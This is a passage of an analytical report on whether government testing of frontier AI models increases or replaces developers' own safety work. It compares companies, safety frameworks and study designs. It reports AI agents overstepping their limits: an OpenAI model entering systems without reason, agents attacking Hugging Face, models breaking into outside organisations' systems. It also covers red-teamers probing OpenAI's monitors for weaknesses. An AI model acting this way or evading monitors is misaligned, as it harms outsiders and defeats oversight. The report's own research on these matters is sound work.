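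| European and state law | From August 2025 | Most or all | Up | OpenAI, for one of its frameworks |
| More capable models | Throughout | All six | Up | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Accidents with AI agents | From July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Up | OpenAI |
| Private assessors | Throughout; inside the companies from 2026 | Mainly Anthropic and OpenAI | Either way | Not applicable |

### Commercial pressure

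The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some tests to days. Competition and government testing had both increased before then. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had launched a rival reasoning model in January, and OpenAI's agreement with the US institute was about eight months old when the report appeared. The dates alone don't show which one mattered, but the people familiar with OpenAI's testing who described the cuts blamed only competition.

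Revenue growth could increase or reduce safety effort. OpenAI's annualized sales had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to TNW. If a new model would raise sales by 5%, a week's delay would cost the company about $38 million, ten times as much as at annualized sales of $4 billion. But the larger company can also afford more safety staff. Growth might therefore both increase safety headcount and shorten tests, so measuring only one would be misleading.

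OpenAI was also cutting costs before a planned sale of shares. TNW reports that Sam Altman told staff to cut back on what he called "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT, and that the company closed Sora, its video-generation app. OpenAI described the change to its Preparedness work as streamlining and denies having disbanded the team. The change probably saved little money, since nobody appears to have lost a job.

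Senior staff were leaving other parts of OpenAI too. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures in 2026 by August, according to TNW. Brad Lightcap, who had been finance chief and operating chief, left that month, and the chief revenue officer announced her departure. The safety leaders who left that summer may therefore have left for the same reasons as their colleagues in sales and finance.

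Plans to sell shares could also increase safety effort, because a serious accident would lower the price investors would pay. Anthropic had this incentive when it filed its prospectus in October 2026.

### Politics and law

President Trump revoked several of President Biden's AI directives in January 2025 and released an AI Action Plan on 23 July, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Orders issued with the plan sped up the construction of data centres and promoted exports of American AI. This policy change would tend to reduce safety effort at all six developers, because a company that expects no regulation has less reason to prepare for it.

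The administration kept the voluntary testing agreements, so government testing continued while other federal pressure on the companies fell. If a developer cut its safety work in 2025, it may have been responding to the policy change rather than relying on government testers.

Federal policy partly changed back with the June 2026 executive order, which set up the voluntary review of up to 30 days. A May draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Trump was due to sign the draft late that month but delayed after industry objections, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the version he signed.

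Industry thus had some influence over how much testing governments did. This also makes it harder to tell cause from effect, because a company that wants to spend little on safety may also lobby for light testing. Its low spending and the light testing would then have the same cause, even if neither affected the other.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. A company that added tests or published more about them after August 2025 may have done so to comply with European law. OpenAI, for example, wrote its governance framework to meet regulatory obligations.

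California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it could affect safety work before then only if companies prepared for it in advance. We could not confirm the terms or dates of the Illinois law. The White House has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws, but it was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. A company that expected it to pass had a reason to delay work that only state law required.

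OpenAI also faced pressure from two state attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, who could review its plan to restructure. In 2025 they wrote to its board, mainly about harm to children, and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. They later allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This gives directors a reason, unrelated to government testing, to delay a profitable release.

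California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

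The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation, the penalties would be only $200,000 per defendant. But a court could count violations differently, and an order to give up profits could cost far more. The suit came too late to explain most of the changes at OpenAI, though the company had known about the investigation since at least October, when it received a subpoena.

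### More capable models

As models become more capable and more dangerous, governments have more reason to test them and companies have more reason to work on safeguards. Government testing could therefore appear to increase a company's safety effort even if it reduces that effort.

The first version of the simple model of effort shows how this could happen. With a = 1, b = 0.5, L/c = 10 and no government testing, the company's best effort was 2.30. If a more capable model doubles the company's loss from a failure, raising L/c to 20, and the government starts one unit of testing at the same time, best effort becomes ln 20 − 0.5, or 2.50. An outsider would see effort rise by 0.20 and might credit the testers. Without the testing, effort would have risen to 3.00, so the testing reduced effort by 0.50.

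Comparing models within one company has a similar problem. UK AISI concentrates on models that represent large jumps in capability, and developers would probably have tested those models most thoroughly anyway. If a company ran more internal tests on the models that went to UK AISI than on minor updates, this would be weak evidence that government testing led the company to do more of its own.

OpenAI has named capability as a reason for extra safety work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which it published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. During limited use by OpenAI's staff, it failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case it went into other parts of the computing system without a good reason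 and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on these failures and improved its safeguards. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The company did this extra safety work because of what its own staff had seen. If it had published only the new tests, outsiders might have guessed that a government institute had asked for them.

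Anthropic gave a more general version of the same reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that more powerful models had needed stronger safeguards and more demanding risk assessments.

### The accidents of 2026 and the companies' responses

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days in July 2026, according to California's complaint. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI reported 80 or more losses of control to California, not all of them attacks on outsiders.

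These accidents led to more safety work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added monitoring to its most capable training runs. Axios reported that the company also paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August. In the autumn, it again paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past restrictions on internet access.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests and delayed the training of one model. It also reportedly moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but we could not confirm the number or how long the reassignment lasted. Even if the number is right, it would overstate the increase in safety effort, because only some of the 150 would be reducing the severe risks that government institutes test for. Reliability engineers may spend their time keeping a service running, and privacy work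 protects customers' data.

Unlike an increase in staff or tests, a pause shows that somebody in the company had the authority to stop work, and it gives existing staff time to improve safeguards. If the company then returns to its old schedule, the gain may be temporary.

The accidents could plausibly have caused almost any increase in safety effort at OpenAI or Anthropic after July 2026. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during that period. The July attack cannot explain Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview, which came in April.

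Some accidents happened during outside testing, so they are harder to treat as a separate cause. OpenAI described UK AISI's July incident and another at the security firm Irregular, where a setup mistake had given models access to the internet. OpenAI then began working to make outside test environments safer. In this case, government testing created more safety work for the company through an accident, not by finding a weakness in a safeguard.

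### Private assessors before the 2026 pledges

Private groups had tested frontier models alongside the government institutes for years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research, and cited the results in o3's system card. A company that wanted to leave testing to others could therefore have relied on either the government institutes or private testers.

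Private evaluation gained deeper access to the companies' models in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally. Such agents may never be released, so a government test tied to a product launch could miss them.

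METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in an account carried by Hindustan Times, that the investigation's scope had caused friction inside OpenAI. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, who led safety and research, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later fired, had warned that METR would get too little access.

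On 22 October METR published the results of another project. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. UK AISI's staff were also attacking developers' monitors by July. If OpenAI repaired its monitoring that autumn, outsiders would need to know who had reported each fault before crediting the government with the repairs.

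### Assessors inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors are members of private evaluation groups who work inside a developer with access to internal material. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". The assessors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

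Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic's employees can talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but it cannot veto a report, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

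Other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae describes three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR had reached the top level.

SE Gyges had objected to the plan a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. The October terms address part of this objection by letting METR publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. In November, METR published a review of the risks from Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. Researchers found the review worrying, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).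 But the terms do not make METR a regulator, and Anthropic still decides what to change.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws mainly on the terms quoted by thezvi.

| Group | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
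| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | No figure | Covers one training run; a broader project on monitoring is not final |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No figure | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

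Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because it shows outsiders what they have missed. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks were a central part of Amodei's proposal.

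Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise", according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired at the same time, said that in his last week there he saw outside groups negotiating over small improvements in access. Both men have a dispute with the company, and Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing it. The two men's objections are nonetheless consistent with the published terms, which give much narrower access than Anthropic gave METR.

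OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm in writing what they have learned informally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

These agreements could affect internal effort in the same ways as government testing. Transluce may find gaps in OpenAI's tests that staff then have to fill, or its review may persuade managers that they need fewer people to check the tests. Goodfire's work is already close to internal effort, because OpenAI's researchers will use it to improve their models. If OpenAI pays for it, the company's safety budget could rise while its safety headcount stays the same.

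The embedded assessors could have caused few of the changes in staff, tests and commitments since 2023, because nearly all of those changes came before the assessors arrived at Anthropic in October and at OpenAI in November. The earlier, smaller private reviews are a more likely cause of those earlier changes.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with company executives on 29 September, also encouraged outside assessment. Five of the six frontier developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed it, as did the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign.

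The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They would monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team would make sure the monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would then check the controls, and an independent board committee would receive the results and see that the company fixed any problems. The accord creates no legal duty. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or test method, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different assessments.

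ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its four agreements supported its commitments under the accord. The accord is unlikely to be the only reason, because Altman had made his pledge 17 days before the signing. thezvi notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning the pledge, and says the company appears to be retreating from that stronger commitment.

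Three of the accord's four layers are work done inside the company, so the accord could increase internal safety work even if government testing did not expand. Microsoft had testing agreements in both Britain and the United States but did not sign the accord, so the accord is a less likely explanation for any increase in Microsoft's safety work after September.

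## Whether the effect of government testing can be isolated

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done if no government had tested its models. The closest substitute is a comparison with a case where governments did little or no testing, such as the same company in an earlier year, a company without an agreement, a risk the institutes rarely test, or a period when testing stopped. The public record allows some version of all four comparisons, but each leaves other explanations open.

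### Before and after the agreements

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records that the US institute announced its agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. By then OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment team, lost many of its AGI safety researchers and rushed its tests of GPT-4o. The agreement could have caused these changes only if the company had acted in anticipation of it.

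OpenAI had reason to expect some government testing. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and UK AISI had started doing so by February 2024. A company that wanted to leave safety work to governments could therefore have started cutting its own almost ten months before the US agreements.

However, such a company would probably have cut the work that the institutes were about to do, and OpenAI did roughly the opposite. Within seven months of the Bletchley summit, it introduced rules for tests much like the institutes' own and closed its Superalignment team, which worked on a subject that UK AISI's first published results did not cover.

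If companies changed their safety work in anticipation of government testing, there is also almost no earlier period to compare with. In November 2023, when the effect may have begun, Anthropic's safety framework was two months old and OpenAI's did not yet exist.

In October 2024, soon after the agreements, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments and OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team. Anthropic published its revised policy less than seven weeks after signing, and the revision was so broad that work on it had probably begun before then.

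Over a longer period, OpenAI closed safety teams at about the same rate before and after it signed the agreement. From January 2023 to August 2024 it closed one or two, depending on whether the trust and safety division it replaced counts as a closure. From September 2024 to November 2026 it closed two or three, depending on whether the Financial Times' account of Preparedness is correct. That is 0.6 to 1.2 closures a year before the agreement and 0.9 to 1.3 afterwards. With so few closures, only a very large change in the rate would be detectable.

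### OpenAI and Anthropic after August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute on the same day, and both also worked with UK AISI. The table compares what happened at each company afterwards. The publication counts and grades come from the Future of Life Institute.

| Outcome | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams closed | Two, or three with Preparedness | None on record |
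| Safety publications, 2024 to 2025 | Fell from 12 to 9 | Rose from 11 to 20 |
| Risk assessment grade, 2024 to summer 2026 | Rose from C to C+ | Stayed at C+ |
| Limits on releasing dangerous models | Relaxed in April 2025 | Relaxed in February 2026 |
| Models held back in 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview, except for selected users |

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed testing agreements, so signing alone cannot explain why Anthropic published more safety research while OpenAI published less. The cause must be a difference between the companies. For example, Anthropic's founders made safety research a central purpose of the company, and it hired Jan Leike and John Schulman from OpenAI in 2024. The testing may also have differed, but the number of models each company submitted and the time testers had with them are mostly not public.

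This comparison cannot show that testing had no effect. Suppose testing reduced each company's 2025 publications by two. Without it, Anthropic would have published 22 and OpenAI 11, and the gap would still have been 11. Testing could even have had opposite effects at the two companies, which is possible under the simple model of effort if one company would lose much more than the other from a delayed release.

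Both companies relaxed their limits on releasing dangerous models. Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped promises to pause, although Meta had no announced agreement with the US institute. Government testing might have influenced the first two companies, but competition could explain the changes at all four.

### Earlier and later signers

A difference-in-differences comparison takes the change at companies that signed agreements early and subtracts the change over the same period at companies that had not yet signed. The subtracted change estimates what would have happened at the early signers anyway. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, so they could serve as the comparison group until then. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreements.

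The Future of Life Institute's publication counts are among the few yearly figures available for such a comparison. They leave out Microsoft.

| Average safety publications per company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.5 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Difference | −2 | 6 | 10 |

Most of 2024 came before the agreements, and papers lag behind research, so 2024 can serve as the last year before any effect. OpenAI and Anthropic averaged three more publications in 2025 than in 2024, while the other two companies averaged one fewer. The estimated effect of the agreements is therefore four more publications per company, which would be crowding in, meaning that government testing increased the companies' own safety work.

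But the gap between the groups was already widening in the early signers' favor. It grew by eight publications from 2023 to 2024 and by only four the following year. If it would otherwise have kept growing by eight a year, the agreements reduced output by four publications per company. The same six numbers can therefore support either crowding in or crowding out, depending on the assumption about the earlier trend. All of the early signers' gain after 2024 also came from Anthropic, since OpenAI's count fell.

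Better data on staff or testing time would not solve every problem with this comparison, because the companies chose whether to sign the agreements. A developer that already planned to expand its safety work may have been more willing to let a government see it, and one with a large safety team could more easily spare people to support the tests. Early signers might then show faster growth in safety effort even if the agreements had no effect.

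Some of the companies in the comparison group also worked with the British institute, so the comparison could understate the effect of government testing. Five months before Google DeepMind signed with CAISI, its extended partnership with UK AISI already included shared data access and joint work on monitoring models' chains of thought, according to AISI. If a full programme of government testing leads a company to run ten more internal tests per model, and the comparison companies already get half as much government testing through Britain, they would run five more. The comparison would then show an effect of five tests, half the true effect.

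UK AISI also influenced companies in ways other than testing. It says it invited developers and researchers to a conference in September 2024 that was meant to speed up the design of safety frameworks. A company that improved its framework afterwards might have been responding to the conference.

The agreements of May 2026 make a second comparison possible, because three companies changed status at once. But the date was not random. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. The same advance in hacking ability would have given every developer a reason to strengthen its own safeguards. Only about ten weeks after the agreements, the attack on Hugging Face gave companies another reason to do more.

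### Framework revisions and the limit of five companies

Changes to safety frameworks are better documented than changes in staff. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and classified each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or new. The developers weakened, removed or moved 75% of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance.

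Zhu did not sort companies by government agreement, but his counts can be sorted that way. The table covers the revisions he traced for the five companies with US agreements. For the three later signers, it includes only revisions known to have come before they signed.

| Developer | Revisions | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 32 | 30 | 94% |
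| Anthropic | October 2024 and February 2026 | 117 | 103 | 88% |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, 2025 | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| xAI | Three in 2025 | 32 | 19 | 59% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two early signers, have the highest shares, averaging 91% compared with 68% for the other three companies. These figures exclude new commitments. Counting new commitments as changes lowers every share, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's are still the highest.

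This is what one would expect if government testing led companies to relax their own rules. With five companies, however, it could easily be a coincidence. A permutation test measures how easily. If the agreements made no difference, any two of the five companies could equally well have been the early signers. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five:

5! / (2! × 3!) = 10

One then calculates the gap for each of the ten groupings and counts the gaps that are at least as large as the real one. Only the real grouping reaches 23 points. The next largest gap, 12 points, comes from pairing OpenAI with Google DeepMind. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in the predicted direction if the agreements had no effect, is therefore 1 in 10, or 0.10.

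The test cannot give a p-value below 0.1 for these five companies, because the real grouping always counts as one of the ten possible groupings. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Adding Meta as a sixth company without an agreement would give 15 groupings and lower the minimum to about 0.067. The test also treats the choice of early signers as random, which it was not.

The age of the frameworks could also explain the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote theirs in 2023, when companies had little experience of applying such rules, and included firm limits that they later found burdensome. Companies that wrote theirs afterwards could promise less, so they had less to weaken.

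Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made a major revision to its framework before August 2024, so we cannot tell whether they became more likely to weaken commitments after signing. A difference-in-differences comparison would require knowing how often they weakened commitments before signing.

xAI does have revisions on both sides of its agreement. In June 2026, eight weeks after signing, it weakened, removed or moved 24 of the 34 existing commitments it changed, or 71%, up from 59% in 2025. For example, it dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test. But the replacement text refers to "systemic risk", a term from the European Union's AI Act, so the company may have been rewriting the framework for European regulators.

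The classifications are uncertain. Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and made the final decisions himself, without a second human coder. A minor change counts as much toward the share as a dropped promise to pause, and a commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counts as weakened.

Finally, a company can weaken a commitment while doing more of what it had committed to. Zhu found that OpenAI's 2023 framework committed the company to keep enabling government access to its models. The April 2025 revision left only a clause that allows outside evaluation at the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this in its list of changes. Yet the next month, OpenAI began months of joint work with UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards.

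### Tested and rarely tested risks

Comparing different risks within one company avoids some of these problems, because the same managers, competitors and investors affect all of its safety work. If government testing leads a company to do less safety work of its own, it should cut back most on work on the risks the institutes test, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. If testing leads the company to do more, work on those risks should increase relative to work on others, such as persuasion.

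OpenAI's record suggests that government testing encouraged the company's own safety work more than it replaced it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from its main safety framework but kept cyber and biological risks. It later added cyber and biology tests for GPT-6 Astra while retiring older ones. OpenAI therefore appears to have maintained its internal work better in the areas that governments also tested.

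Shared priorities could produce the same pattern. A successful biological attack could kill many people, so governments and companies both have reason to focus on that risk. OpenAI's framework already covered cyber and biological risks before UK AISI had published any results.

Persuasion is not a clean comparison either, because UK AISI studies it too. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* lists effects on society among the subjects of the institute's tests. AISI later published large experiments on how models persuade people and on whether chatbots misinform voters. These were general research projects, so they probably put less pressure on a company than a test of its next model would, but they were still government scrutiny.

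Google DeepMind, however, added manipulation to its framework, so the institutes' focus on other risks did not stop the company from taking this one more seriously. OpenAI also brought manipulation back in its later governance framework.

The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of testing if a company moves people between risks. Suppose ten employees work on cyber risk and ten on persuasion, and the company moves four from persuasion to cyber because UK AISI's testers need support. Cyber now has eight more people than persuasion. An outsider who looked only at that difference would report strong crowding in, even though the company's total safety staff has not changed.

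A stronger comparison would use the different dates on which UK AISI began work on new risks, such as misaligned behaviour and sabotage of safety research. Monthly records of companies' internal work on each risk would show whether that work changed each time. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026, but the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month that UK AISI published its work on monitors, so the timing cannot show whether UK AISI's work was the cause.

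### The gaps in British testing

If UK AISI's testing stops for a while, a company that had relied on it should do more of its own testing, and a company that had feared the institute's findings should do less. British testing had three such gaps in 2026.

| Gap | Length | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations | About nine weeks, from late July | Other tests continued, and the companies were responding to accidents |
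| UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | One model, in September | American organisations still tested the model |
| The White House asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI | 17 days from the first report to the reversal | US authorities still reviewed the models |

A gap in government testing is most informative when someone other than the developer causes it. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, those reasons could also have affected its internal tests. ITPro reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model, but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the White House request. If LBC is right, the gap is closer to a natural experiment, because the company did not choose it.

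Even then, the gap could show only the effect of losing British testers. Anthropic might not have needed to replace their work if the American testers covered the same risks.

The gaps were also too short for some effects to appear. A company cannot usually recruit a safety researcher in 17 days, and it would have planned its tests of the models launched on 22 September well before that date. A change in the number of tests or the hours staff worked might appear within a few weeks, but the companies do not publish those hours.

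The accidents of that summer could make even a large response to government testing hard to isolate. UK AISI's own incident took place between 25 and 28 July, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack at the same time. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had broken into real organisations' systems.

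Two models released in the first three days of September 2026 allow one comparison between companies. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but not Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had run many more internal tests than it did for its previous Mythos model, while OpenAI's testing stayed level, that would be weak evidence that government testing crowds out companies' own. But the comparison covers only one model from each company, and OpenAI had rated Astra critical for cyber risk, which required extra work whether or not the government tested it.

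### Direct claims about cause

We found no study that estimates how government testing changed a developer's own safety work, and no interview or company statement about what a developer would have done without the testing. Our search concentrated on research papers, so we could have missed an interview.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose first author is a former OpenAI adviser, comes closest to isolating the effect of government testing. It says that pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and CAISI identified safety problems that developers fixed before release. It adds that expecting an independent review "may encourage investing in more robust mitigations earlier in development".

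The repairs match what OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2025. The claim about earlier investment is a prediction, and the paper has no measurements to support it. Brundage and colleagues were also arguing for more outside auditing, and several of them work for groups that assess AI companies. They do not examine whether auditing might lead a company to reduce its own safety work.

Neither company said whether its own testers would have found those faults later, or which other projects its engineers put aside. An interviewer could ask safety managers which tests they had planned before they learned that an institute would examine the model, and which tests they dropped or added afterward. Dated test plans would be better evidence than the managers' memories.

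### Data and a design that could answer the question

A useful study would need records from each developer, kept under one set of definitions:

- monthly staff hours and computing power for safety work, divided by risk, with support for outside testers listed separately
- the dates when internal, private and government testers first got access to each model
- every internal test the company planned, with the date of the plan and whether staff ran the test
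- each serious fault, with who found it, when, and how long the repair took
- each request by safety staff to delay a release, with the outcome

The companies would not have to publish these records, because an independent statistical team could hold them in confidence and release only totals and results. UK AISI and CAISI should not run the study alone, since they have an interest in finding that their work helps. The institutes already know when they received each model, and publishing those dates would at least show which internal changes came first.

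Random selection would solve the problem of companies and institutes choosing what to test, which even perfect records would not. The institutes could keep testing every model that represents a large jump in capability and draw lots for smaller updates, many of which they now leave untested. No especially dangerous model would then go untested for the sake of the study.

A two-stage draw could let researchers separate the effect of expecting a government test from the effect of its findings. The first draw would set each eligible model's chance of being tested at either 20% or 80%, and the company would learn which before its staff planned and began their own tests. Any average difference in effort between the two groups before the second draw would come from the expectation alone. The second draw would determine whether the government test took place. Comparing tested and untested models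 within each group would then show how much work the test itself created or replaced.

The study could take several years. If internal testing hours typically vary by 40% around their average, researchers would need about 63 cases in each of two equal groups, or 126 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change at the usual 5% significance level. If six companies each released four eligible models a year, and the institutes drew lots separately for three risks in each model, there would be 72 cases a year, and the study would take a year and nine months. Detecting a 10% change would require four times as many cases and take about seven years.

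Randomly choosing which risks to test has a drawback, because a company might move staff from an untested risk to a tested one. Researchers could avoid this by randomly choosing whole models and measuring total safety effort. But that would provide only 24 cases a year, so the same study would take more than five years.

A staggered design would suit a risk that the institutes do not yet test for before release, such as manipulation. They could add the six developers to the programme in random order, one every three months, until all had joined. Companies still waiting would serve as the comparison group. There are 720 possible orders, so the lowest possible p-value from a permutation test would be 1 in 720, compared with 1 in 10 for the agreements that companies actually signed. With only six companies, the study would still miss small effects.

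Companies would have to accept the draw voluntarily. If a developer refused some tests, researchers should still compare models by what the draw assigned, not by whether the test took place. Otherwise the companies' choices would bias the comparison again.

Staff might also record ordinary engineering as safety work once they knew someone was counting their hours. Researchers could check the reported hours against test logs and computing records, which are harder to inflate.

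Randomly selecting models for testing would show the effect of testing one more model, but not how companies would behave if the institutes did not exist, because every developer in the study would know that government testers might examine its most capable models. To learn about that, researchers would need records from before November 2023, which only the companies can supply.
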